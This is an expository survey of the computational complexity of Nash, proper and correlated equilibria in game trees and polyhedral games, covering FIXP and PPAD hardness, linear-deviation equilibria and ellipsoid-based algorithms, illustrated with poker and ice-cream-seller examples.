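When player 3 holds a low card after two passes, opening wins 2 if both opponents have low cards and loses 2 otherwise, while passing gives 0. Player 3 is therefore indifferent only if both opponents have low cards with probability 1/2. This probability is the product of one factor that depends on player 1's strategy and one that depends on player 2's. Eliminating the other unknowns from the four indifference conditions leaves 5α² − 21α + 6 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is irrational. Nash found that the game has no other equilibrium, so no algorithm can write an exact equilibrium as fractions, although the game takes only a few hundred bits to describe.

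### Near an equilibrium, or almost one

The problem has two relaxations. The first is to find a profile whose coordinates are all within δ of those of some true equilibrium. The second is to find an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Both δ and ε are written in binary.

In 2007, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function computed by a circuit that can add, subtract, multiply, divide, and take maxima and minima. FIXPₐ is the version in which a point within δ of a fixed point is enough. They proved that getting within δ of a Nash equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete for games with three or more players given as payoff tables. If the circuits can multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD. This matches the change from three players to two, where the equilibrium conditions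 become linear because expected payoffs no longer involve products of different opponents' probabilities.

Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any fixed number of players, two or more, but an ε-equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium. For example, if D gets ab instead of a + b for choosing 0 in the addition game above, C's probability becomes the product ab. A chain of such groups can square a number repeatedly, which turns 1/2 into 1/4, 1/16 and, after n steps, 2^(−2ⁿ). If another player's best choice depends on whether this last number is positive, the wrong choice lowers that player's payoff by only 2^(−2ⁿ). An ε-equilibrium allows the wrong choice unless ε is even smaller, and writing such an ε takes more than 2ⁿ bits, which is over a billion for n = 30. In their paper on potential games, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that such a small ε can be necessary even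 when three players have identical payoffs.

Etessami carried both results over to trees with perfect recall and any number of players:

| Goal | Complexity for trees |
|---|---|
| **Within δ of a Nash equilibrium** | FIXPₐ-complete |
| **Within δ of a perfect equilibrium** | FIXPₐ-complete |
| **No player can gain more than δ** | PPAD-complete |

Hardness follows from the results for tables, so the new contribution is showing that trees are no harder. Etessami's proof splits each player into separate agents, one for each information set, instead of using the sequence form. It requires every agent to choose each action with at least a small positive probability. The payoff table of the agents' game is exponentially large, but each agent's expected payoff is a polynomial with at most one term per terminal position, so a small circuit can compute it. Etessami uses these payoffs to build a continuous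 function on behaviour strategies whose fixed points are approximate perfect equilibria of the tree.

Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou announced a reduction from trees to tables in 2006. Etessami reports an error in their proof sketch, which assumed that behaviour strategies always determine a probability distribution over the nodes of an information set. They do not determine one if the players never reach that set. The three later sent Etessami a correction.

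The best general upper bound on these near-equilibrium problems is polynomial memory, which allows exponential time. For practical use, *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) develops a smooth counterpart of Lemke's path for n-player game trees. The method adds logarithmic terms to the payoffs to keep all sequence probabilities positive, then follows the resulting curve of equilibria as these terms shrink to zero.

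### Constant error

Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that Nash equilibria in two-player games given as payoff tables have no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Their result left open the case of a constant error ε, such as 1% of the payoff range.

For two-player games given as payoff tables, allowing a constant error ε does make an equilibrium easier to find. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that if each player has n pure strategies, there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes equally over about (log n)/ε² of them, with repeats allowed. Trying all such mixes takes about n^((log n)/ε²) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some constant ε, essentially no faster algorithm exists, assuming that PPAD's model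 problem takes exponential time.

The same search is much less useful for game trees. A player with k information sets and two actions at each has n = 2ᵏ plans, so log n is proportional to k and the number of steps is exponential in k²/ε².

With many players, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can be PPAD-complete even when the allowed error is a constant. Rubinstein proved this in 2015 for polymatrix games in which each player has two strategies and interacts with at most three others. When these are written as polyhedral games, each player's strategy set is a line segment, and the game has a very short description.

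### Perfect and proper equilibria

In von Stengel's example, player 1 may stay out because they fear that player 2 will play l. Equilibrium refinements are meant to rule out equilibria that rely on implausible threats. Reinhard Selten introduced one such refinement, perfect equilibrium, in 1975. A perfect equilibrium is a limit, as ε goes to 0, of profiles in which players use every pure strategy with positive probability but use each suboptimal one with probability at most ε.

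This does not rule out the threat if mistakes affect whole plans. If player 1 mistakenly plays "in, S" three times as often as "in, T", then l is player 2's best reply. But against l, S gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and T gives 2, so S is the worse mistake. Proper equilibrium requires each worse pure strategy to be at most ε times as likely as any better one. T must then be much more likely than S, so player 2 prefers r and player 1 goes in.

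Selten's definition for trees, where mistakes occur separately at each information set, also rules out the threat. This definition applies to single moves, while the other definition of perfect equilibrium applies to vertices of the strategy polytope. Jean-François Mertens showed in 1995 that in some trees no equilibrium is perfect in both senses.

The number of vertices is a serious obstacle to computing proper equilibria. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 in each of 30 coordinates, and choosing 1 lowers the payoff by 1 in the first coordinate, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. All 2³⁰ vertices then have different payoffs. Zhang and colleagues point out that, even in an ε-proper equilibrium with ε = 1/2, the largest single mistake, choosing 1 in the last coordinate, must have a probability so small that writing it takes about half a billion bits. The limit as ε goes to 0 can still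 be short to write, so they studied how to find the limit.

Their proof that this is NP-hard for polyhedral games starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether given whole numbers w₁, …, w_d can be assigned plus and minus signs so that the signed sum is 0. They use these numbers to build a two-player game in which both players receive the same payoff.

1. Player 1 picks a point z of the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, subject to w · z ≤ 1, or passes. The polytope is the convex hull of these options and has a short list of inequalities.
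2. The payoff is w · z, or −1/2 for passing, plus a term too small to change the ranking of player 1's vertices. Vertices with w · z = 1 come first, then solutions of the partition problem with w · z = 0, then passing, and then all other vertices, which give −1 or less.
3. Player 2 chooses 0 or 1. The small term makes 1 the better choice exactly when 1 − w · z is more than twice the probability of passing, where z is now the mean of player 1's mixture.
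4. If the partition problem has a solution, player 1's mistakes include it far more often than passing, and player 2 chooses 1. If it has none, passing is the most likely mistake, and player 2 chooses 0.

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a solution exists because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, so player 2 chooses 1 in every proper equilibrium. For 1, 1 and 3, every signed sum is odd and so cannot be zero, and player 2 chooses 0. Finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard, so the problem cannot be in PPAD unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

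In trees, it is enough to rank sequences. For each sequence σ, let u*(σ) be the best payoff the player can get from a plan that makes all the moves in σ. Zhang and colleagues require x(σ) ≤ ε · x(σ′) whenever u*(σ) < u*(σ′). Working backward from the last decisions gives all the values u*(σ), and given these values, the constraints are linear. The limits as ε goes to 0 are exactly the proper equilibria, even though the definition with vertices has exponentially many constraints. In two-player trees, a suitable ε for the computation has polynomially many bits.

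Anagnostides and colleagues studied refinements in potential games, such as route choice, where a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who deviates. A profile of vertices that maximizes the potential is always a Nash equilibrium, so players don't need to randomize. Finding a pure equilibrium, which can be done by repeated small improvements, is PLS-complete. They proved that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is also PLS-complete, both in game trees and in polyhedral games given by explicit inequalities.

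| Problem | Trees | Polyhedral games |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium, two players** | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| **Proper equilibrium, two players** | PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
| **Within δ of a proper equilibrium, three or more players** | FIXPₐ-complete | NP-hard |
| **Pure perfect equilibrium, potential games** | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

If all drivers in a route-choice game have the same start and destination, a pure perfect equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. In some potential games, repeated best replies reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in others the reverse is true.

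Refined equilibria can also be hard to recognize. To check a Nash equilibrium, one computes each player's best reply and compares payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that checking whether a given profile is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even for three-player payoff tables in which all players have identical payoffs. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues use a definition of PPAD that does not require solutions to be easy to check.

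## Equilibria against linear deviations

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by following a rule for disobeying the mediator. Such a rule assigns a replacement to every pure plan that the mediator might recommend. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has 27 reduced plans and therefore 27²⁷ rules, a number with 39 digits. With Aumann's inequalities, we can treat each recommended plan separately instead of listing the rules, but we still have to compare every plan with every other. For player 2 in the 13-card version, that takes about 4.5 quadrillion inequalities. Allowing players fewer rules gives a weaker kind of equilibrium that can be much easier to compute.

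Let each player p of a polyhedral game have a set Φₚ of functions from the strategy polytope Aₚ to itself. Farina and Pipis define a Φ-equilibrium as a probability distribution μ over profiles s of vertices such that

E[uₚ(s)] ≥ E[uₚ(φ(sₚ), s₋ₚ)]

for every player p and every φ in Φₚ, where E is the expectation when the mediator draws s from μ. A larger set Φₚ imposes more conditions, so fewer distributions satisfy them.

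### From constant functions to all functions

The ice-cream sellers' game illustrates the main cases. To turn it into a game tree, let chance pick Saturday or Sunday with equal probability, and let both sellers learn the day before they choose. This halves all payoffs, which affects no comparison, so the payoffs below are those of the original game. Each seller's strategies still form a square. Before play, the mediator draws a recommendation to each seller for each day. The last column of this table counts the rules that replace each of the four possible recommendations with a pure strategy:

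| Equilibrium | Functions in Φ | What a seller may use to decide about Saturday | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse correlated** | Constant | Nothing | 4 |
| **Extensive-form correlated (EFCE)** | Trigger deviations | The recommendation for Saturday | 16 |
| **Linear correlated** | Linear | The recommendation for one day, either Saturday or Sunday | 36 |
| **Correlated** | All | Both recommendations | 256 |

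In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player can only choose between obeying the mediator and committing to a fixed strategy before hearing any recommendation. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) introduced the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the mediator generates a move for every information set before play but reveals each move only when the player reaches that information set. A player using a trigger deviation obeys until a particular recommendation arrives and follows a fixed plan from then on. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player told to bet with the jack could check and fold instead. In sequence form, this deviation adds x(bet) to both x(check) and x(check–fold) and then sets x(bet) to 0, so it is linear in x.

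Linear deviations include every trigger deviation, and they also let a player consult recommendations for information sets that play has not reached. A function a + bx₁ + cx₂ that stays between 0 and 1 on the square is a weighted average of 0, 1, x₁, 1 − x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₂. Each of these six functions depends on at most one day's recommendation, and choosing one of them for each day gives the 36 rules. Fujii proved a related result for Bayesian games in 2023. In those games, linear deviations amount to lying to the mediator about one's type and then possibly replacing the recommended action.

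Here are four arrangements for the sellers, each with the strongest of the four conditions that it satisfies:

| Arrangement | Strongest condition |
|---|---|
| On Saturday, both open with probability 3/4, and otherwise a coin toss decides who opens. On Sunday, a coin toss decides who opens. | Coarse correlated |
| Both open on both days, or they take one day each in either of the two possible ways, with probability 1/3 for each case. | EFCE |
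| Both open on both days with probability 1/2. Otherwise they take one day each (two ways), or one seller opens on both days and the other stays shut (two ways), with probability 1/8 for each case. | Linear correlated |
| A coin toss decides who opens on Saturday only and who on Sunday only. | Correlated |

In the first arrangement, a seller told to open on Saturday meets the other seller with probability 6/7 and has an expected payoff of −3/7, so it would do better to stay closed. But following the recommendations earns 9/8 on average over the two days, and no plan fixed in advance earns more than 1.

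In the second arrangement, a seller who hears only Saturday's recommendation to open expects a payoff of 1 from obeying. A seller who also hears Sunday's recommendation can tell when both sellers will open on both days. That seller can follow the rule "open on a day exactly when told to shut on the other", which replaces opening on both days with shutting on both and leaves one-day recommendations unchanged. This rule is linear and raises the expected payoff from 4/3 to 2.

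The recommendation "both" is bad advice in the third arrangement too, since obeying it yields −2/5 on average. But a linear rule φ must satisfy φ(shut) + φ(both) = φ(Saturday) + φ(Sunday), because the two pairs of vertices have the same midpoint. If φ changes "both" to "shut" and leaves the one-day recommendations alone, it must therefore change "shut" to "both". The recommendation is "shut" with probability 1/8, and changing it to "both" lowers the payoff by 2, so the expected loss exactly cancels the expected gain.

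In games given by payoff tables, linear deviations are as strong as arbitrary ones. Any rule for replacing the vertices of the strategy simplex extends to a linear function, because each point of a simplex is a weighted average of its vertices in exactly one way. This equivalence fails in game trees. Farina and Pipis (2023) introduced the linear correlated equilibrium for trees in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* and showed that it lies strictly between the correlated equilibrium and the EFCE.

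### Deviations and averages

A linear function φ commutes with taking averages. If a player draws vertices sₖ with probabilities λₖ, then

Σ λₖ φ(sₖ) = φ(Σ λₖ sₖ),

so the mean after the deviation depends only on the mean before it. When the players randomize independently with means x₁, …, xₙ, a deviation by player p therefore changes that player's expected payoff from xₚ · gₚ(x₋ₚ) to φ(xₚ) · gₚ(x₋ₚ). If xₚ is a fixed point, meaning that φ(xₚ) = xₚ, the deviation gains and loses nothing, whatever the payoffs are.

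Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function from a polytope to itself. If φ is linear, we can find one with a linear program, since φ(x) = x is a system of linear equations. Constant functions count as linear here because each strategy vector has a coordinate that always equals 1, such as x(∅) in the sequence form, and multiplying the constant by that coordinate gives a linear function.

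The rule "if told to open on both days, stay shut" is not linear, because two mixtures of vertices with the same mean can have different means after the rule is applied.

### The ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's 2008 algorithm for succinct games, the ellipsoid against hope, also relies on fixed points. It starts from a linear program with one unknown μ(s) for each profile: maximize Σ μ(s) subject to Uμ ≥ 0 and μ ≥ 0. The matrix U has one row for each deviation "player p plays j when told i". Any nonzero solution becomes a correlated equilibrium after scaling, and scaling it up shows that the maximum is infinite. The dual program,

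find y ≥ 0 with Uᵀy ≤ −1,

therefore has no solution. For the 50 people around a table, it has 50 · 2² = 200 unknowns and 2⁵⁰ inequalities.

The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on this program even though it is infeasible. At each step, the method produces a y, which gives each player a rate of switching from each strategy i to each strategy j. For each player, the algorithm then finds a mixed strategy for which the flow into every pure strategy equals the flow out, which is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain. If the players randomize independently with these mixed strategies, switching does not change their expected payoffs, so the weighted average of the left-hand sides of the dual inequalities is 0. Any solution would make this average at most −1, so y violates the averaged inequality, and the method uses that inequality to cut the ellipsoid.

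After L steps the ellipsoid is so small that the method stops and returns "unsolvable". It has used only L inequalities, so those L have no common solution. By duality, some mixture of the L independent randomizations is a correlated equilibrium, and a linear program with L unknowns finds the weights.

In 2010, Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar found an error in this argument. An average of dual inequalities can take more bits to write than any one of them, so a starting radius and stopping volume that work for the original program may not work for the small one. They gave a symmetric three-player game, with two strategies per player, on which the algorithm can miss every exact equilibrium. The game's only correlated equilibrium that is a mixture of symmetric product distributions has irrational probabilities.

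Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the algorithm by turning each randomization into a single pure profile. They go through the players in order and fix a pure strategy for each, keeping the expected value of the left-hand side at or above 0. Such a strategy always exists because the current value is an average over the player's strategies. Each cut is then one of the original inequalities and takes no extra bits. The resulting equilibrium also has a small support (the set of profiles with positive probability). For the 50 people, the support contains at most 1 + 50 · 2 = 101 of the 2⁵⁰ profiles.

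The algorithm can also run when nobody knows all the payoffs. In Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour's version, a coordinator runs the ellipsoid method and sends each randomization to the players, who compute and return the parts of the cut that depend on their own payoffs. Jiang and Leyton-Brown adapted this procedure to pure profiles, so that it reaches an exact equilibrium with polynomially many bits of communication.

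### Where the original algorithm stops

The dual program has one unknown for each pair of a player's pure strategies, and the repaired algorithm may have to try all of a player's strategies. Both versions therefore need games of polynomial type, in which each player has few pure strategies. For 13-card poker with a house cut, the dual would have about 4.5 quadrillion unknowns, even with only reduced plans.

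Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel adapted the method to game trees in 2008 by replacing the correlated equilibrium with the EFCE. They showed that polynomially many linear inequalities express the EFCE conditions if one adds a vector v of auxiliary variables. These inequalities have the form Az + Bv ≥ 0, where z gives the probability of every profile of plans. The vector z is exponentially long, but the dual,

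find y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≤ −1 and Bᵀy = 0,

has only polynomially many unknowns.

For each y with Bᵀy = 0, Huang and von Stengel construct behaviour strategies with short descriptions. The left-hand sides of the inequalities in Aᵀy ≤ −1 average to 0 when weighted by the probabilities these strategies induce. Their algorithm had the same precision problem as the original algorithm, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired it by fixing a move at one information set at a time. The repaired algorithm finds an exact EFCE that mixes polynomially many profiles.

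Von Stengel and Forges had already shown that, for two-player trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, polynomially many constraints describe the whole set of EFCEs, so one can also optimize over it. The set of full correlated equilibria has no such description unless P = NP.

### The Correlator and the Deviator

Huang and von Stengel's construction depends on the details of trigger deviations. Farina and Pipis replaced it in 2024 with a simpler algorithm that works for any polytope of linear deviations and any polyhedral game that meets mild conditions. They built on Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler's 1989 existence proof, which treats the search for an equilibrium as a two-player zero-sum game.

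The Correlator chooses a distribution μ over profiles of vertices. The Deviator chooses y = (φ₁, …, φₙ), one linear deviation for each player of the original game. The Correlator's payoff is the total amount that the players would lose by deviating:

Σₚ E[uₚ(s) − uₚ(φₚ(sₚ), s₋ₚ)].

If μ guarantees at least 0 against every y, then μ is a Φ-equilibrium. To check player p's condition, suppose the Deviator chooses the identity function for every other player. All other terms are then 0, so player p's term must be at least 0. If some Φₚ does not contain the identity, adding it does not change the equilibria.

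Each φₚ is a matrix with dₚ rows and dₚ columns, where dₚ is the dimension in which player p's strategy vectors lie. The payoff is linear in the entries of these matrices, so the Deviator controls N = Σ dₚ² numbers. Both players of Kuhn poker have 13 sequences, which gives N = 13² + 13² = 338. The Correlator has far more choices:

| Game | Numbers the Deviator controls | Profiles the Correlator can mix |
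|---|---|---|
| **Kuhn poker** | 338 | 1,728 |
| **13-card poker** | 5,618 | 107 trillion |

The value of this game is 0. The Correlator's linear program is in general too large to write down, so the algorithm works with the dual problem, which is to find a y, scaled up as necessary, that limits the Correlator's payoff to at most −1 on every profile. No such y exists because the value is 0, but the algorithm still uses the ellipsoid method to search for one, as the original algorithm does.

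### A good enough response

Whenever the ellipsoid method proposes a y, it needs a reason to reject it. If y is not a positive multiple of a valid combination of deviations, the separation oracles for the sets Φₚ supply a violated inequality. Otherwise, the algorithm needs a profile s on which the Correlator gets at least 0. Farina and Pipis call a procedure that finds such a reply a good-enough-response oracle, because the reply need not be the best one. It works as follows:

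1. Compute a fixed point xₚ of φₚ for every player p. If the players randomize independently with these means, the Correlator's payoff is 0.
2. Write x₁ as a weighted average of at most d₁ + 1 vertices, which Carathéodory's theorem allows. The Correlator's payoff is the same weighted average of the payoffs at these vertices, so at least one of them gives no less than the current payoff. Fix player 1's strategy at that vertex.
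3. Do the same for players 2 to n. The result is a pure profile on which the Correlator gets at least 0.

Suppose that the Deviator tells both ice-cream sellers to do the opposite of every recommendation. The only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2), which is an even mix of "shut" and "both". The procedure then goes through these stages:

| First seller | Second seller | Correlator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
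| (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| Both | (1/2, 1/2) | 2 |
| Both | Shut | 8 |

Fixing the first seller at "shut" would have given −2, and then fixing the second seller at "both" would have given −4. On the final profile, the first seller earns 6 by obeying and 0 by doing the opposite, and the second earns 0 by obeying and −2 by doing the opposite. The gains from obeying, 6 and 2, add up to 8, so the proposed y violates the inequality for this profile.

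Carathéodory's theorem removes the need for polynomial type. Jiang and Leyton-Brown search all pure strategies of a player, while Farina and Pipis search at most dₚ + 1 vertices. That bound is 14 for a player in Kuhn poker and 54 in the 13-card game. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver gave an algorithm that finds suitable vertices using only a separation oracle for the polytope.

Suppose the oracle has returned the profiles s⁽¹⁾, …, s⁽ᴸ⁾ by the time the ellipsoid method gives up. The same run also proves that no y holds the Correlator to −1 on all of these L profiles. Some mixture of them therefore guarantees the Correlator at least 0, and a linear program finds its weights a₁, …, a_L:

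find a ≥ 0 with Σ aₖ = 1 such that the mixture gives the Correlator at least 0 against every y.

A vertex of the solution set has at most N positive weights, so the algorithm returns an exact equilibrium that uses at most 338 profiles for Kuhn poker and at most 5,618 for 13-card poker.

### Conditions and running time

The theorem of Farina and Pipis has these conditions:

- Each Φₚ is a polytope of linear functions that map Aₚ to itself.
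- Every Aₚ and every Φₚ has a polynomial-time separation oracle and facet-complexity at most ψ.
- The game has the polynomial utility gradient property: when the players randomize independently, one can compute each player's expected gradient in polynomial time.

Game trees have the gradient property because a gradient is a sum with at most one term per terminal position. If each payoff can be written in at most log u bits, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in N, log u and ψ. It was the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact linear correlated equilibria in game trees with perfect recall.

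Encoding length determines where the ellipsoid method starts and stops. Each inequality of the dual takes at most φ bits, where φ (here a number, not a deviation) is the larger of ψ and 2N log u. As with the polytopes discussed earlier, short inequalities imply short solutions, so the method can start from a ball of radius 2^O(N²φ). It stops at a precision of 2^(−O(N⁵φ)), where the remaining region is too small to contain a full-dimensional set of solutions. Reaching that precision takes a number of steps proportional to N⁶φ. Because the solution set might be flat, the method may have to restart in a lower dimension up to N times, which gives O(N⁷φ) oracle calls in total.

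Converting to pure profiles matters here for the same reason as in Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair. It makes each cut a row of the Correlator's payoff matrix, so φ also bounds the cut's length, and the same radius and stopping precision are valid for the program with only L rows.

For Kuhn poker, N⁷ is about 5 × 10¹⁷, even before multiplying by φ. The bound is polynomial but is little help in judging practical use, and Farina and Pipis list finding a faster method of similar generality as an open problem. Learning algorithms are more practical when a small error is acceptable.

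### Why a best response would be too hard

Ordinary methods for large zero-sum games compute a best response at each step. Farina and Pipis proved that computing the Correlator's best response is NP-hard, even for constant deviations in two-player trees. They start from a known construction that turns a logical formula into a tree. A profile's total payoff in this tree is at most 2, and it equals 2 exactly when the profile encodes a satisfying assignment.

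They add an opening question to the tree that asks each player whether they want to play. If either answers no, both get 0. If the Deviator chooses the constant deviation "always answer no" for both players, deviating yields 0, so the Correlator's payoff is the sum of the two players' payoffs. A best response maximizes this sum, so it finds a satisfying assignment if there is one.

A good enough response to the same y is easy to find. The fixed point of a constant function is its value, so both players answer no and the Correlator gets 0. The construction also explains why the algorithm finds some equilibrium but cannot be made to find the one with the largest total payoff. Finding an equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard for both the EFCE and the linear correlated equilibrium.

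### Describing all linear deviations

The algorithm needs a separation oracle for the set of linear functions that map a sequence-form polytope to itself. A matrix B defines such a function if Bs is a valid strategy for every vertex s, but there may be exponentially many vertices to check. Farina and Pipis showed in 2023 that polynomially many linear constraints are enough to describe this set.

Linear programming duality gives a way to see this. Let the strategies be the vectors x ≥ 0 with Fx = f, and consider the condition that the k-th coordinate of Bx is never negative. If bₖ is the k-th row of B, this means that the minimum of bₖ · x over all strategies is at least 0. By duality, that is true exactly when some vector q satisfies

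Fᵀq ≤ bₖ and f · q ≥ 0.

These inequalities are jointly linear in bₖ and q. The same method handles the flow equations for Bx if each is split into two inequalities. For player 1 in 13-card poker, checking the signs of all coordinates at every vertex would take 53 · 1,594,323 inequalities, about 84 million. The dual version takes 53 · 54 = 2,862 inequalities, plus 27 auxiliary variables for each coordinate.

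The description in the 2023 paper uses only the coefficients 0, 1 and −1, so its facet-complexity is low as well. The paper's theorem also covers linear functions from a sequence-form polytope to any other polytope with a short list of inequalities.

Farina and Pipis first used this description for learning. They followed a template by Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, in which a player in a repeated game runs an ordinary learning algorithm that picks a deviation φₜ in each round t, and then plays a fixed point xₜ of φₜ. Since φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ, applying φₜ doesn't change the player's payoff. So if the algorithm's choices do almost as well as the best single deviation in hindsight, no single deviation would have improved the player's payoff by much. When all players learn this way, their average play over T rounds is a linear correlated equilibrium up to an error proportional to 1/√T, whereas the ellipsoid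 method gives an exact equilibrium.

### Convex sets without a list of inequalities

The linear deviations of a polytope are easy to recognize given a short list of its vertices or inequalities. With vertices, one checks that the function maps each of them into the polytope. With inequalities, one solves a linear program for each to see whether the function can move some point of the polytope past it. Some polytopes, such as the one for connecting towns by road links, have no short list of either kind, and a general convex set has no finite list.

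*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves that a separation oracle for the strategy set does not always help. Suppose the set is either a ball in d dimensions or the same ball with a small cap sliced off in an unknown direction. The function x → −x maps the whole ball to itself, but it is not a valid deviation on the sliced ball because it sends points opposite the cut into the missing cap. An algorithm that can only test whether given points belong to the set can distinguish the two cases only by testing a point in the cap. Exponentially many disjoint caps fit on the ball, so the algorithm may need exponentially many tests.

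They avoid the problem by never deciding whether a function is a valid deviation. Given any linear function φ, their semi-separation oracle returns either a fixed point in the strategy set or an inequality that φ violates and every valid deviation satisfies:

1. Find the point p in the set for which the distance between φ(p) and p is smallest. If the distance is 0, return p.
2. Otherwise, let w = φ(p) − p. Because p is the closest case, φ moves every point of the set some way in the direction w.
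3. Find the point q of the set that lies farthest in the direction w. Since φ moves q even farther, φ(q) lies outside the set. Return the inequality φ′(q) · w ≤ q · w, which holds for every valid deviation φ′.

On the sellers' square, the function that adds 1/2 to the first coordinate has no fixed point, and the oracle rejects it because it moves (1, 0) to (3/2, 0), outside the square. The function that doubles the first coordinate also maps some points outside the square, but it has (0, 0) as a fixed point. The oracle returns that point, and the algorithm can use it as a good enough response even though the deviation is invalid. A cut is still correct if it removes invalid deviations along with valid ones, because the dual has no solution that the cut could remove.

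With this oracle, Daskalakis and colleagues compute an ε-approximate linear correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε). They compute an approximation because curved sets, such as discs, can force irrational coordinates.

### Low-dimensional non-linear deviations

The rule "if told to open on both days, stay shut" replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₁x₂ and x₂ with x₂ − x₁x₂. It is not linear in x₁ and x₂, but it is linear in x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, study deviations of the form

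φ(x) = K m(x) + c,

where m is a fixed function that lists k′ features of the strategy x, and the matrix K and the vector c vary. If x has d coordinates, such a deviation has k = k′d + d adjustable numbers, and k is the dimension of the set.

Polynomials of a fixed degree are the standard example. Suppose the sellers plan for 30 days instead of two. The dimension grows with the degree as follows:

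| Degree of the polynomials | Features k′ | Dimension k |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30 | 930 |
| **2** | 495 | 14,880 |
| **3** | 5,455 | 163,680 |

With polynomials of degree 2, a seller can react to the recommendations for two days together, and with degree 3, to those for three. Reacting to all 30 together requires degree 30, which makes the dimension extremely large.

Non-linear deviations create two difficulties for the ellipsoid method. It is hard to decide whether a polynomial maps a polytope to itself, even for a low-degree polynomial and a polytope described by explicit inequalities, and it is hard to compute fixed points. Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed point of a deviation φ with an expected fixed point, a distribution over strategies x for which the average of φ(x) − x is approximately 0. The deviation then barely changes the player's mean strategy, and only the mean affects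 the payoff when the other players randomize independently.

An approximate expected fixed point is easy to find. We apply φ repeatedly from any starting point x and choose one of the first T points x, φ(x), φ(φ(x)), … uniformly at random. Applying φ to the chosen point changes it on average by the difference between the point after the last step and x, divided by T, because the intermediate points cancel. An error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε steps. To make the time polynomial in log(1/ε), Zhang and colleagues instead find the expected fixed point by running a smaller ellipsoid against hope to completion within each step of the main one.

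Their algorithm computes an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of players, k and log(1/ε). They also show that players can learn such equilibria in a number of rounds polynomial in k and 1/ε. Against an adversary, a learner needs at least √k/4 rounds unless ε is fairly large, so the number of rounds must grow at least polynomially with the dimension.

Expected fixed points are less useful in concave games, where averaging strategies can change a player's payoff. Linear deviations are still easy to handle in these games because one can compute true fixed points. For low-dimensional non-linear deviations, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε for general concave payoffs and in log(1/ε) for quadratic ones.

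## Correlated equilibria against all deviations

In a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's full sense, no player can gain by following any rule for disobeying the mediator, including rules that react to all of the player's recommendations at once. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time when the game is given as a payoff table, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended this result to succinct games of polynomial type. In 2008, they and von Stengel and Forges left open whether an algorithm can find even one correlated equilibrium in polynomial time when players have exponentially many pure strategies.

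Anagnostides and colleagues describe one obstacle to proving that the answer is no. The known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness do not work for convex solution sets, and correlated equilibria form a convex set because an average of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. In October 2026 the same group overcame this obstacle for polyhedral games given by explicit inequalities. In November, Cheval and colleagues proved that the problem for game trees is in PPAD.

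### Recommending points or vertices

In the October paper, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), the mediator can recommend any point of a player's polytope, not only a vertex as in the previous section. An ε-correlated equilibrium is a distribution over such recommendations in which no rule for deviating from them raises a player's expected payoff by more than ε.

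Marks's conversion, described earlier, shows that the choice between points and vertices makes no difference. The vertex that a player hears depends only on the point originally meant for that player, so it carries no extra information about the other players. Any gain from disobeying the vertices was already available against the points, so the conversion also preserves ε. The other direction needs no conversion, because vertices are points.

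The conversion can lengthen the list of profiles, because a point in d dimensions may need d + 1 vertices. With two players in d dimensions each, one profile of points can become (d + 1)² profiles of vertices. This growth is polynomial for a fixed number of players. If the mediator may recommend points, a Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium with a single profile, so finding a correlated equilibrium is never harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

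### Fixed sets

PPAD-hardness proofs usually start from the fixed points of a continuous function f. Anagnostides and colleagues use a looser notion, fixed sets. A fixed set of f is a nonempty finite set S in which every point is a weighted average of the values f(s) for s in S.

A fixed set with one point is a fixed point. A cycle, in which f maps each point to the next and the last back to the first, is also a fixed set. For f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the fixed point is 1/2, and 0 and 1 form a cycle. The set {0, 0.3, 1} is also a fixed set, but it is neither a single point nor a cycle. Its images are 1, 0.7 and 0, and all three points lie between the smallest and the largest image.

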